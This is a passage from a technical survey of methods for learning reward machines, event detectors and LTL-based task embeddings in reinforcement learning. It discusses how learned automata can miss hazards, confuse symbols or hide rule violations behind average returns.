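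For the car, JIRP found optimal policies within 100,000 training steps. Ordinary Q-learning with an enlarged state stayed near zero reward for up to two million steps, as did a hierarchical method. In an office world and a Minecraft-like world, the other two methods had reached only 60% of the optimal reward by the time JIRP converged. The practical version of JIRP adds counterexamples in batches, reuses Q-functions across equivalent states of successive machines, and infers machines with a polynomial-time algorithm. Such an algorithm is not guaranteed to find the smallest machine, which the convergence proof requires.

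### Machines that remember what the robot cannot see

If parts of the environment are hidden, a machine can predict every reward and still be useless as memory. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an agent that sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button makes a cookie appear in either the red or the blue room, and eating the cookie earns a reward of 1. One detector reports that the agent has just eaten a cookie, so a one-state machine predicts every reward correctly. But this machine does not record whether the agent has pressed the button or which room it has searched.

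Toro Icarte and colleagues considered looking for the machine whose best policy earns the most reward. In the cookie example that machine has three states, but finding it means computing an optimal policy for every candidate. They looked instead for a machine that helps to predict what comes next. They call a machine perfect if, for every history,

Pr(next observation, reward | whole history) = Pr(next observation, reward | current observation, machine state, action).

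The perfect machine here has four states: no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, a cookie in the red room, and a cookie in the blue room. An optimal policy for a perfect machine is also optimal for the original problem.

Predicting images would be expensive, so the method predicts only labels. Let N(u, l) be the set of labels that ever followed label l in machine state u. The method minimises the sum of

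log |N(u, l)|

over all steps in the training traces. Suppose the agent is in the hallway and may next find itself in the hallway, the yellow room, or the red or blue room with or without a cookie. With the one-state machine, all six labels occur and each hallway step costs log 6 = 1.79. Once a machine state records that the cookie is in the red room, an empty red room and a cookie in the blue room are impossible, and the cost falls to log 4 = 1.39.

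The search starts from a random machine, scores every machine that differs from it in one transition, and moves to the best one it has not already visited. The designer sets a maximum number of states, because splitting a state never worsens a machine's score on the training traces. In three partially observable domains, this approach significantly outperformed deep reinforcement learning methods that used recurrent networks as memory.

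The score depends only on which labels are possible, so an imperfect machine can also get the best score. The guarantee that perfect machines score best assumes unlimited traces from a policy that tries every action after every observation. Sharing experience between machine states, as QRM does, also becomes unreliable. A step on which the agent finds a cookie cannot happen in the state for "no cookie", so replaying it there biases the Q-values.

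### Learning from noisy labels

One false label is enough to enlarge N(u, l) permanently. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, suspect that this kind of method copes badly with errors for that reason. An exact method such as JIRP has a different problem, because it must explain every false label as if it were part of the task. Their own method, Prob-IRM, may leave some traces unexplained at a price. It looks for the machine with the lowest value of

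length of the machine's rules + total penalty of the traces it fails to explain.

Prob-IRM turns each noisy trace into several ordinary ones by flipping a weighted coin for every proposition at every step. A coffee detection with probability 0.9 thus appears in about nine samples out of ten. Identical samples merge and their penalties add up, so failing to explain a common trace carries a larger penalty than failing to explain a rare one. A logic-programming system called ILASP then finds the best machine. Prob-IRM learns a new machine when the current one predicts too poorly whether runs reach the goal, hit a dead end or remain unfinished.

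Parac and colleagues published a revised version in 2026. The two versions compare as follows:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Q-table over rounded beliefs about the task state | Neural network that receives the beliefs directly |
| Tasks | Three in a gridworld office | The same three, and three with moving balls |
| Probability that a detection is correct | 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 | 1, 0.9, 0.8 |
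| Source of training traces | Observed runs | Observed runs and the previous machine |
| Tasks with weaker results | Coffee and mail at 0.5; four locations in order at 0.8 and 0.5 | Four locations in order at 0.8 |

In these results, only the detectors for the first event or events that the task requires were noisy. Elsewhere, agents with learned machines usually did about as well as agents with handcrafted ones. When all three detectors in the coffee task were noisy, the 2024 version did not finish within 24 hours at 0.5, and the reported practical limit was about 0.75.

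The 2026 comparison also included an older method that learns reward machines without allowing for noise. It matched Prob-IRM in the office when labels were perfect, but with noisy labels its performance dropped and it never learned to visit the four locations. A recurrent network without a reward machine failed on all the office tasks and the hardest ball task, though it eventually solved an easier ball task.

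Longer tasks remain a problem. With detections correct 80% of the time, the 2026 agents did well on sequences of up to three locations, worse on four and very badly on five. If each required detection is right with probability 0.8, all of them are right in 51% of runs with three locations and 33% with five, so the learner has fewer clean examples of success. The search also gets slower. ILASP took under 1% of the running time for the coffee task, but for four locations at this noise level it took 27% on average and 75% in the worst case.

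Both papers report average returns, not success rates. This matters for safety because agents that break rules at different rates can have the same average return. In the 2026 experiments, the return is 1 for a success, −1 for a dead end and 0 for an unfinished run. An average of 0.8 could mean that the agent succeeds in 80% of runs and leaves the rest unfinished without breaking a rule, or that it succeeds in 90% and breaks a rule in 10%.

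Letting Prob-IRM ignore traces for a penalty can also keep it from settling on a machine. Parac and colleagues give an example in which a robot may visit either A or B, the penalties for ignoring traces add up to 10, and each additional transition adds a penalty of 6. The program never includes both places, because the extra transition would always add more to the total penalty than it removed. It learns a machine for A, switches to one for B when runs to B become common enough, and later switches back, even with perfect labels. Parac and colleagues consider endless cycling unlikely in practice. Even in this contrived example, the number of new runs needed for another switch grows exponentially, from one or two at first to about 500 million by the hundredth machine.

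### Learning from behaviour without rewards

Rewards may be unavailable when the robot learns by watching an expert. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, assume that an observer sees the expert's positions, actions and labels, but neither the rewards nor the expert's machine state. The observer can still record how likely each action is in state s after label sequence σ, which they call the prefix tree policy:

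π(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, u), where u is the machine state after reading σ.

If the expert acts differently in the same place after two label sequences, the sequences must lead to different machine states. In cell 2 of the corridor, the expert moves right if it has not yet visited the shelf and left if it has, so a machine with only one state cannot be correct. Shehab and colleagues collect all such pairs of sequences and give them to a SAT solver, again starting with one state and adding more until a machine fits. They then use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the machine's rewards from the expert's behaviour. Only this last step needs a model of the environment and the assumption that the expert acts optimally.

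Label sequences of length |S| · u² are provably long enough to recover the machine up to "policy equivalence", where |S| is the number of environment states and u is the maximum number of machine states. Two machines are policy-equivalent if their optimal policies look the same to the observer. The bound is conservative; for a patrol through four rooms it is 16 × 4² = 256, but sequences of length 6 were enough to leave only the true machine and copies of it with renamed states.

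The observer has to estimate the action probabilities from a finite number of demonstrations, so Shehab and colleagues accept a pair of sequences only if the difference in behaviour is statistically clear. For two actions and a permitted error of 0.001, their formula requires 17 visits to the same cell after each sequence if the expert always goes right after one sequence and always left after the other. If the expert goes right 60% of the time after one and 40% after the other, it requires 415 visits.

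Some accepted pairs will still be wrong, so the method uses a solver that satisfies as many pairs as possible. One test used a million trajectories of a simulated robot arm that touched three targets in a fixed order. With an error setting of 0.001, 1.9% of the 1,472 pairs were false, and an ordinary SAT solver found no machine. The tolerant solver found two machines that differed in more than their state names. Both remained after the false pairs were removed using the true machine, so the data were not enough to distinguish them. From 200 recorded runs of thirsty mice in a maze, the method found a single machine with separate states for seeking water and for what came afterwards, but it was limited to two states.

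Policy equivalence can hide a safety violation. In one block-stacking task, the robot had to build two configurations in order without passing through a forbidden one. Success earned a reward of 1 at every step from then on. Passing through the forbidden configuration earned a reward of 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. In both final states the robot's actions no longer affected its reward, so the expert acted at random. The true machine had four states, but the method found a consistent machine with three. When Shehab and colleagues allowed four states, they obtained more than 1,000 solutions. They say that longer sequences are needed to recover a unique machine of the original size. But longer sequences cannot separate success from violation in this task, because the expert behaves identically after both.

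The smaller machine can still give different rewards on transitions into a merged state, so a robot trained on it may avoid the forbidden configuration as well as the expert did. However, an engineer cannot tell afterwards from the machine's task state whether a violation occurred.

### Demonstrations and questions

Learning an LTL formula from demonstrations is ambiguous for the same reason. Shehab and colleagues call the problem inherently ill-posed and note that existing methods restrict the search to templates or particular classes of formulas. These methods may also need many runs labeled as satisfying or violating the formula.

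Suppose a learner considers only two formulas for the corridor, F(a ∧ X F b) with and without the rule G ¬h. It can assign a probability to each and update both after every demonstration. If people who were free to enter the work area did so on 5% of their runs, 45 demonstrations without an entry would raise the odds in favour of the rule about tenfold, since 0.95⁴⁵ is roughly 0.1. But an expert who takes the shortest route never goes past the shelf, whether or not the work area is forbidden. These demonstrations are equally likely under both formulas, so they don't change the odds, however many there are. A learner that prefers short formulas would then drop the rule.

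Only one of the two formulas allows a run that visits the shelf, the work area and then the bench, so the learner can settle the matter with one question by asking a person whether that run is acceptable. With eight candidates, three yes-or-no questions are enough if each rules out half of the remaining candidates. Angluin's L* algorithm from 1987 learns whole automata from questions, and some methods for learning reward machines use it. It asks whether the target automaton accepts particular sequences and whether its current guess is correct. Few people could reliably answer the second kind of question, because they would have to compare an automaton with everything they want from the robot. The learner also cannot discover a rule about people in cell 5 by asking questions if no proposition refers to cell 5.

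### Hazards that do not affect the data

A robot may enter the work area and still not learn that entry is forbidden. In the corridor, an entry ends the episode with a reward of 0. The two-state machine already fits such a run if {h} leaves the state unchanged and gives no reward, so a search for the smallest machine omits the *violated* state. The car in Xu's example can learn its rules because it loses the final reward if it breaks one, and the machine needs a separate state to predict that loss. Prob-IRM can learn a forbidden event from a single bad outcome because it uses information about which runs hit a dead end and requires the machine to reject them.

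A robot trained on the two-state machine would still avoid cell 5 in this corridor, because entering it ends the episode before delivery. In a building where the shortest route crosses the work area and entering it doesn't end the episode, nothing in the machine would keep the robot out.

Methods that learn from exploration also need the robot to make the mistakes they learn about. If JIRP's machine is wrong about {h}, only a run that enters the work area can provide the counterexample. This is acceptable in a simulator if the simulator contains the hazard and reports it.

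Violations also become rarer as the policy improves, and Prob-IRM may then treat them as noise. The 2026 version counters this by giving successes, dead ends and unfinished runs equal total weight and by generating extra examples from the previous machine. It can still ignore rare kinds of violation. With the default settings, the penalties add up to 3,200, and the program discards any trace with a penalty below 2. A label sequence that makes up less than about 0.2% of the dead-end examples therefore does not affect the machine.

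Parac and colleagues also acknowledge that a small machine can omit a necessary step. If the robot can reach the office only by way of the coffee machine, "reach the office" is enough to account for every success, and the learned machine leaves out the coffee. If someone then opens another door, the robot will go to the office without getting coffee. It would likewise skip a mandatory safety check that the old layout made unavoidable. They suggest adding, as negative examples, traces up to some chosen length that the machine accepts but the environment cannot produce. They note that the right length depends on the task, and that a general solution may need a causal model of how events depend on one another, which they leave to future work.

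An engineer can write the rule for a known hazard by hand. The rule G ¬h, meaning that hazard h never occurs, needs an automaton with only two states, which can run alongside a learned machine for the delivery. The learner then cannot drop the rule, however few violations the training data contains.

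## Learning the events from raw observations

A program can learn an automaton from labels only if someone has already written a labelling function. Symbol grounding is the problem of connecting a symbol such as "at the shelf" to the sensor readings in which it holds. In the corridor, a lookup table with six entries is enough. For a robot with a camera, the symbol covers every image the camera could take at the shelf, in any light and from any angle, and there are too many of these to list.

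An engineer can train a detector on labelled images, but labels are expensive. Several newer methods learn from rewards or from an expert's behaviour instead, and others need only a small labelled dataset or a pretrained model.

### Training a detector from reward errors

A neural reward machine keeps a known automaton and learns the labelling function. Umili, Argenziano and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Reward Machines*, introduced the idea for images, and three of the four authors developed it further in *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024). A neural network takes an observation and outputs a probability for each symbol. The automaton holds a probability for each task state and updates them all at once:

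new q = Σ P(σ) · (q · T_σ), summed over all symbols σ.

Here q is the list of task-state probabilities, and T_σ is a matrix that contains the automaton's transitions for symbol σ.

Suppose the corridor robot has a probability of 0.8 for *nothing collected* and 0.2 for *collected*. It then takes a picture at the shelf, and the half-trained network outputs 0.6 for {a} (shelf), 0.3 for ∅ and 0.1 for {h} (work area). Each symbol moves its share of the probability along the automaton's transitions:

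| Symbol | Probability | *Nothing collected* | *Collected* | *Violated* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0 |
| {a} | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| {h} | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| New task state | | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

This is the same arithmetic as the belief update for noisy detectors, so it also treats repeated views of the same thing as independent evidence. Here, however, the rewards train the detector. The update uses only multiplication and addition, so a program can calculate how a small change in any network weight would change the predicted reward.

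Suppose the robot drives back to the bench, and the network assigns {b} a probability of 0.5 for the picture taken there. The probability of *delivered* is then 0.66 × 0.5 = 0.33. The robot receives the delivery reward, so the prediction has an error of −ln 0.33 = 1.11. Raising {b} to 0.9 for the bench picture would reduce the error to 0.52. Also raising {a} to 0.9 for the earlier shelf picture, with the added probability taken from ∅, would reduce it to 0.21. Training therefore raises both probabilities, although neither picture is labelled with its events.

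The 2023 experiments used a grid world in which an agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem in either order, then go to a door, while avoiding lava. The agent saw an image of the grid that did not show what it had already collected. In one test, Umili and colleagues used 40 recorded episodes of 30 images each, half of them successful, to train the detector, and kept 20% of the data for testing. The machine predicted the rewards with top accuracy. A general-purpose recurrent network reached only 40% because it almost never predicted the rarest reward values. In another test, an agent retrained the detector every 40 episodes while learning the task, and it outperformed an agent with a recurrent memory over three runs.

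The reward at each step depended on how close the task state was to completion, so it changed as soon as the agent picked something up. This helps the network a lot, because with a single reward at the end of the episode, it would have to learn from that reward alone which of the 30 images had mattered.

Other methods can also use detectors trained this way. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) uses a neural reward machine to train the detector for an agent that follows LTL formulas. After each label, the agent reduces its formula to what remains to be done. This step requires discrete symbols, so gradients from the ordinary reinforcement learning loss cannot pass back through it to train the detector.

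### Symbols that can trade places

In the grid world, the detector never reached full accuracy on single images, even when the machine predicted every reward correctly. The agent may collect the gem and the pickaxe in either order, so the two symbols are interchangeable in the machine. A detector that swaps their labels therefore leads to the same predicted rewards as a correct one. Umili and colleagues call these two symbols "ungroundable".

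The swap is harmless as long as the task stays the same. If an engineer later adds the rule "never pick up the gem", the agent will avoid the pickaxe and take the gem.

Hazards are even more ambiguous. Suppose the corridor also contains a puddle, and entering either the puddle or the work area ends the episode with the same reward. Both symbols lead to *violated*, so the network doesn't have to tell them apart and may use one symbol for both. If an engineer later buys a waterproof robot and deletes the rule about puddles, this could also remove the restriction on entering the work area, and the robot could drive into people there.

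Training on more tasks can rule out swapped names. If another task requires the gem before the pickaxe, swapped names predict the wrong rewards. In the corridor task, the shelf and the bench have different roles, so the network can use the rewards to distinguish them if the robot has visited them in both orders. Even then, the network may attach a symbol to the wrong observation. If the robot never turned back at cell 3 during training, a detector for cell 3 predicts the rewards as well as a detector for the shelf.

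### Learning the automaton and the symbols together

*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) also removes the need for a known automaton. People supply only the number of symbols and the number of task states. Training fits the transition matrices and the reward table, together with the detector, to recorded observations and rewards. At regular intervals, the program refits the machine to the agent's latest experience. The agent's policy receives the observation and the current task-state probabilities.

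Dewidar and Umili divide the raw scores of both the detector and the automaton by a "temperature" between 0 and 1 before turning them into probabilities. Raw scores of 2 and 1 become 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, but 0.993 and 0.007 at 0.2. A low temperature therefore pushes the detector toward a single symbol and makes the machine behave more like an ordinary automaton. An output of 0.993 also need not correspond to a 99.3% chance of being right, which matters to an engineer setting a cautious threshold for forbidden events.

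The experiments used a grid in which the agent had to visit items, some in a fixed order. A harder group of tasks added items that the agent always had to avoid. The agent received either its coordinates or a 64 × 64 colour image. Over five runs per task, the method generally earned more reward than agents with recurrent memories, and its lead was largest on the tasks with forbidden items. Dewidar and Umili attribute this to the immediate, unambiguous penalty for a violation. The method therefore learns about hazards most easily when the agent encounters them during training, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

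Rewards were nearly the same with 5 task states as with 30, so the number of states doesn't seem to need careful tuning. Dewidar and Umili always set the number of symbols to the true value of five, which they acknowledge is unrealistic in many applications.

They also describe the method as far more explainable than a recurrent network, because an automaton is finite and compact. The training rewards they report do not measure explainability. A machine with 5 symbols and 30 states has 150 transitions to read, and its symbols are only numbered outputs of a network. Because the automaton is learned too, the five symbols can be numbered in any of 120 ways and fit equally well, as long as the transitions are relabeled to match.

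The network's probabilities add up to 1, so exactly one symbol is true at a time. If a person can walk up while the robot is at the shelf, "shelf" and "person nearby" need a combined symbol, and each further proposition doubles the number of combinations.

### Transitions that test the observation directly

Another way to avoid a separate labelling function is to write the tests into the automaton. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) presents symbolic reward machines, in which each transition has a guard, a formula over the observation itself. For example, a symbolic reward machine checks whether 5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6, where an ordinary one would need the label "left office".

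When an engineer writes the guards, the hand-written part has only moved into them. Krug and Neider's version of QRM for these machines gave exactly the same results as ordinary QRM, as they expected. The practical benefit is that standard simulators, which output observations but no labels, work without modification.

The learning algorithm LSRM revises its machine when rewards contradict it, as JIRP does, but it uses an SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver with arithmetic. In one variant, the user supplies a list of possible guards. In the other, the user supplies only a template, such as a box with a lower and an upper limit for each number in the observation, and the solver chooses the limits. The user also sets how many guards each task state may have.

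In one simulated office task, the robot had to visit the left office, then the right office, and then return to the start, earning rewards of 1, 2 and 10 in turn. Both variants learned optimal policies on a grid and good but suboptimal ones with continuous coordinates. The learned boundaries of the left office were within about 0.002 of the true ones, in a building where each cell is 1 wide. The algorithm also did well on a task in which a simulated car had to climb the hill on its right, return to the valley and nearly stop, and then climb the hill on its left. As with the neural reward machine, the rewards were informative. Each subgoal in the office task had its own reward, so the solver could identify exactly when the robot had reached it.

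The accuracy of a learned box depends on where the robot has been. Suppose it has entered a work area at x = 5.4 and driven safely at x = 4.6. Every limit between those two values fits the data, and the solver may choose any of them. A robot that treats the chosen limit as the edge of the hazard could be off by up to 0.8 metres. To locate the edge precisely, the robot has to drive close to it on both sides.

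A learned machine can also miss hazards that the robot never entered during training. For observations that no guard covers, the algorithm adds a transition that leaves the task state unchanged and gives a reward of 0. Unless a learned guard happens to cover such a hazard, entering it counts as an uneventful step.

Box templates also need observations in which each number measures a meaningful quantity, such as position or speed. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 brightness values, and no set of limits on those values describes a shelf that may appear anywhere in the picture. An engineer who uses box templates on a real robot therefore still has to build the component that converts images into coordinates.

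### Composing tasks from a few labelled runs

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) still uses labels but reduces how many an engineer needs. A detector for each proposition is trained once, on a fixed set of labelled runs. An engineer can then write any number of reward machines with those propositions. For each new machine, the robot practises in the environment and uses the detectors to calculate its own rewards.

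Training the detectors takes relatively little data because the dataset has to cover situations in which the propositions are true or false, but doesn't need examples of the tasks. For a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes, 350 runs were enough to train 11 detectors. A person operated the arm and recorded ordinary actions like opening drawers and lifting boxes, as well as mistakes like dropping a box or pulling a drawer too far. The person never deliberately handled more than one box in a run. For a grid world with coloured shapes, the dataset consisted of 5,000 runs of random movement.

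Detectors alone were not enough for the arm, because random movements almost never lift a box. The same dataset is therefore used to train a value function for each proposition and each negated proposition, which estimates how close the robot is to making it true. The program combines these estimates much as STL robustness does, using the smaller value for "and" and the larger for "or". If the value for "red" is 0.9 and the value for "triangle" is 0.7, the estimate for "red and triangle" is 0.7. This can be far too high, because the robot may be near a red circle and a green triangle but a long way from a red triangle. The estimates only shape the reward, and with standard potential-based shaping such errors would not change the best policy. However, Li and colleagues left out the discount factor because this worked better in practice, and they acknowledge that doing so weakens the theory.

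They averaged the return over five training runs, using the true labels for evaluation:

| Task | Best run in the dataset | Full method | Without shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: red, blue, then green object, never a triangle | 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Arm: hold the red box as long as possible | 736 | 1,538 | 0 |
| Arm: pick up each of the three boxes in order | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Arm: uncover the green box if necessary and lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 |

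Picking up all three boxes is the clearest evidence that the robot can combine what it has learned, since no run in the dataset came close to doing it. The grid task with forbidden triangles most resembles a safety test. A violation scored −1, so an average that rounds to 1.00 over 500 evaluation episodes allows at most one violation.

A robot that computes its own rewards has no outside signal to correct its detectors, and reinforcement learning will exploit any mistake that raises the reward. This happened with one baseline, a single network trained on the same data to predict the rewards for whole tasks. On the arm tasks, it gave the robot high rewards while the true return stayed near zero. The separate detectors did much better, but Li and colleagues caution that wrong detectors can still cause harmful behaviour even when the reward machine is correct.

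The experiments also still depended on a hand-written labelling function, which used the simulator's exact knowledge of the scene to label the training runs. On a physical robot, people would have to label the runs, and the team suggests crowdsourcing this work.

### Grouping raw states by what an expert does next

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, infer a reward machine without using labels or rewards. Their earlier method recovered one from an expert's behaviour when the labels were known. The new method must also infer which states share a label.

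The evidence again comes from pairs of histories that end in the same place but lead the expert to act differently. In cell 2 of the corridor, the expert prefers to go right after the route 2, 3, 2 and left after the route 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, so the two routes must lead to different task states. A SAT solver searches for a grouping of cells and a set of transitions that separate all such pairs.

These two routes alone do not show that the expert's choice depends on reaching the shelf in cell 4. A machine that switches between two task states at every visit to cell 3 also distinguishes the routes, because the first visits cell 3 once and the second visits it twice. The route 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 rules out this machine, because the expert still goes right after visiting cell 3 twice without reaching the shelf.

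The active version of the method looks for informative routes like this one. It samples machines that still fit and searches for pairs of slightly longer routes that lead to the same task state in some of the machines and to different states in others. The best pair splits the sample in half. If the expert acts differently after the two routes, that pair eliminates the half in which they lead to the same state. The method then adds the useful pairs to the SAT problem and moves on to longer routes.

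Shehab and colleagues tested it on 4 × 4 grids where the robot sometimes slipped into a neighbouring cell. In a warehouse task, the robot moved between a pickup and a drop-off point and avoided a danger zone of four cells. More than 150,000 machines fitted all the routes of length 3, and the team kept 10,000 of them. With samples of 100 machines, the active method found the true machine and the true grouping of cells in all 15 trials by length 12. Choosing pairs at random had still not narrowed down the candidates by length 20.

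For a patrol through four rooms, the active method needed far less memory than using every route:

| | Every route | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Longest route | 9 | 13 |
| Pairs of routes | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for the pairs | 24.8 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Total running time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

With samples of 200 machines, 96.6% of trials ended with 36 solutions, which differ only in the names of the task states and labels. They would remain indistinguishable with any amount of this kind of data. The method can group four cells together, but a person has to recognise them as the danger zone.

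To learn without labels or rewards, the learner needs a complete model of how the robot moves and the expert's exact action probabilities after any route it queries. This includes routes through the danger zone, because the solver can distinguish those cells only if visiting them changes the expert's later actions. Shehab and colleagues describe the work as a foundational step and not yet a practical system.

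### Camera demonstrations and vision-language models

*Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (Baert, Malomgré and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that learns from recordings of an expert performing a task, such as building a pyramid. A camera that sees the whole workspace records each demonstration. A program converts the images into compact features and clusters similar features, and the clusters become the subgoals. The program then constructs a reward machine from these subgoals, so nobody has to define an event such as "second block placed" in advance.

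The method assumes that each image contains everything the robot needs to choose its next action. An image of a half-built pyramid shows how far the task has progressed, but an image of the corridor robot does not show whether it has passed an inspection point. Clustering also finds only events that appear in the recordings, so if the expert never knocks the pyramid over or reaches toward a person, no cluster represents those events.

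Vision-language models, which are neural networks trained on large collections of images and text, can name events without labels collected for each task. In *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), such a model receives an image of a robot's surroundings and a list of statements such as Cooked(patty1), and labels each statement true or false. For the first image of a run, it may also use the label "unknown". The model also proposes which facts to track.

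*From Pixels to Predicates* notes that a separate query for each fact would probably be more accurate than checking many facts in one query, but much slower. For a rule about people in the work area, an engineer needs to know how much less accurate the combined query is. GPT-4o succeeded at naming colours in the Traffic Light experiment, but that is little evidence that it can recognise a partly hidden person.

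An "unknown" answer could be useful for safety. If a robot cannot tell whether it has collected a part, it could assume that it has not and check again before delivering. If it cannot tell whether a person is in the work area, it could assume that someone is there and stop.

### How close the experiments come to a real robot

Each method replaces part of the engineer's work and leaves another part in place:

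| Method | Observations | Learns from | Learns | People supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umili and colleagues | Images of a grid | Rewards | Event detector | Automaton, list of symbols |
| Dewidar and Umili | Grid images or coordinates | Rewards | Detector and automaton | Numbers of symbols and states |
| Krug and Neider, with templates | Positions and speeds | Rewards | Guards and automaton | Form and number of guards |
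| Li and colleagues | Grid images or object positions | Labelled runs | Detectors, progress estimates | Propositions, labels, reward machine |
| Shehab and colleagues | Grid cells | Expert's action probabilities | Groups of cells, automaton | Model of the environment, limit on states |
| Baert and colleagues | Camera images | Demonstrations | Subgoals, reward machine | Demonstrations, full camera view |

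The methods that remove the most manual work have been tested in the simplest settings. Dewidar and Umili's agents and Shehab's robots move on small grids, where the same place always looks the same. Krug and Neider's simulated car moves continuously, but its observations are exact. The simulated arm in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* performs the tasks closest to a working robot's, but its detectors receive the positions of the boxes and the gripper instead of camera images. On a physical robot, a separate vision system would have to estimate those positions, and its errors would affect every detector.

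### Writing a safety rule with a learned symbol

To use a learned symbol in a rule such as G ¬h, an engineer has to know what the symbol means and how often the detector misses it. The methods differ greatly in how easy this is. An engineer can check a guard such as 5 ≤ x < 6 against a floor plan, and move the limit outward by half a metre if it is too tight. Shehab's groups of cells can be coloured in on a map. With a vision-language model, the symbol already has an English name, but the model may not apply that name as the engineer intended.

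A symbol in a neural reward machine is one output of a network. An engineer can look at the images that activate this output and guess that it means "work area", but the only errors among those images are false alarms. The dangerous errors occur when an image of the work area does not activate the output, and finding them requires independently labelled images. If the output is activated by all 3,000 images in an independent test set showing the work area, the engineer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about one in 1,000 such images under the same conditions.

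Testing therefore requires the labels that the method avoided in training, at least for hazards. An engineer who has to collect them anyway could train the hazard detector directly on some of them and let the robot learn about shelves and benches from rewards, since a mistake there only wastes a trip.

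## One controller for many specifications

A one-hot task state ties a policy to one automaton, so an engineer has to retrain the corridor robot for every new formula, even one that requires only moves it has already learned. For example, the vector that meant *collected* in the original automaton might mean "first valve checked" in the automaton for an inspection round, and the old policy would respond by driving to the bench.

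To avoid retraining, the policy needs a description of the task state that means the same thing in every task. Most methods use an embedding, a list of numbers computed from the formula or the automaton. The policy is trained on many different tasks and must then carry out new ones without further training, which researchers call zero-shot generalisation.

### Rewriting the formula after each step

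One such description is the part of the formula that the robot still has to satisfy. Formula progression, which Bacchus and Kabanza applied to planning in the 1990s, computes it by rewriting the formula after every label:

- A proposition becomes true if it is in the label and false otherwise.
- ¬, ∧ and ∨ stay in place, and the rules apply to their parts.
- X φ becomes φ.
- F φ becomes (φ rewritten) ∨ F φ.
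- G φ becomes (φ rewritten) ∧ G φ.
- φ U ψ becomes (ψ rewritten) ∨ ((φ rewritten) ∧ φ U ψ).

Take the corridor formula, F(a ∧ X F b) ∧ G ¬h. On the empty label, a becomes false, so a ∧ X F b is false and only F(a ∧ X F b) remains of the first half. In the second half ¬h becomes true, which leaves G ¬h. The formula has not changed. On {a}, a becomes true and X F b becomes F b, so the first half is now F b ∨ F(a ∧ X F b). Any run that satisfies the second option also satisfies the first, and a program can shorten this to F b. The successful run looks like this:

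| Labels read | Remaining formula | Task state |
|---|---|---|
| ∅, ∅ | F(a ∧ X F b) ∧ G ¬h | nothing collected |
| {a} | F b ∧ G ¬h | collected |
| ∅, ∅, ∅ | F b ∧ G ¬h | collected |
| {b} | G ¬h | delivered |

A step into the work area would have made G ¬h false, and therefore the whole formula false. The remaining formula carries the same information as the task state, but it also has a meaning outside this automaton. Any task reduced to "reach the bench and stay out of the work area" has the same remaining formula, whatever came before.

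### Giving the remaining formula to a network

In *LTL2Action*, Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a policy that receives the robot's observation and an embedding of the remaining formula. They proved that an optimal policy with these two inputs earns as much reward as an optimal policy that remembers the whole history. The robot gets a reward of 1 when the formula becomes true and −1 when it becomes false.

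This reward does not suit every formula. After a delivery, the corridor formula reduces to G ¬h, which never becomes true, so the robot earns no reward for delivering and has no incentive to leave cell 2. The designer would have to use ¬h U (a ∧ X(¬h U b)) instead, which becomes ¬h U b when the robot reaches the shelf and true when it reaches the bench. No such substitute exists for formulas that require endless patrols.

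A graph neural network computes the embedding. The network represents the formula as a tree with an operator or a proposition at each node. Every node starts with a vector for its symbol and repeatedly combines it with the vectors of the nodes directly below. After several rounds, the vector at the top serves as the embedding. Before it controls a robot, the network can learn much of this by playing a game in which it makes one proposition true at each turn and tries to satisfy the formula in as few turns as possible.

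Vaezipoor and colleagues tested the method mainly in a 7 × 7 grid with 12 letters, each in two cells. In one family of tasks, the agent had to visit letters in a given order and avoid others, and the letters to avoid changed along the way. The family contains over 970 million tasks. Average total rewards over 30 training runs were:

| Input to the policy | Tasks like those in training | Up to six steps in a row instead of three | Three parallel parts instead of two |
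|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining formula, pretrained network | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Which letters help or hurt right now | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Original formula, recurrent memory | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 |

The policy in the second row is short-sighted. In another test, the agent had to go to a blue square and then to either a red or a green one. Each room had a blue square, but its door locked behind the agent. A policy given only "go to blue" picks the right room half the time, while LTL2Action learned to pick it every time.

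Like Prob-IRM's average returns, these totals do not show how often the agent broke a rule. An agent with a total of 0.64 could have broken a rule on up to 18% of runs.

### Embedding automata instead of formulas

In Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, the policy receives an embedding of a finite automaton.

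Automata can express some tasks that LTL cannot, such as "toggle the switch an even number of times". But there is no natural distribution of automata to train on, and changing one transition can alter the whole task.

Their solution uses the fact that every path through an automaton is a series of reach-avoid tasks. To get from one state to the next, the robot has to reach a label that causes the transition and avoid labels that lead elsewhere. In the corridor, it must reach {a} while avoiding {h}, then reach {b} while avoiding {h}. For training, a program generates random chains of such tasks, redirects a few transitions at random, and merges equivalent states. The resulting automata can contain loops and shortcuts as well as simple chains.

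An engineer can also give the robot several automata to satisfy at once. Combining five ten-state automata into one could take 100,000 states. The network instead reads the five separately, 50 states in all, and joins them at a single "and" node.

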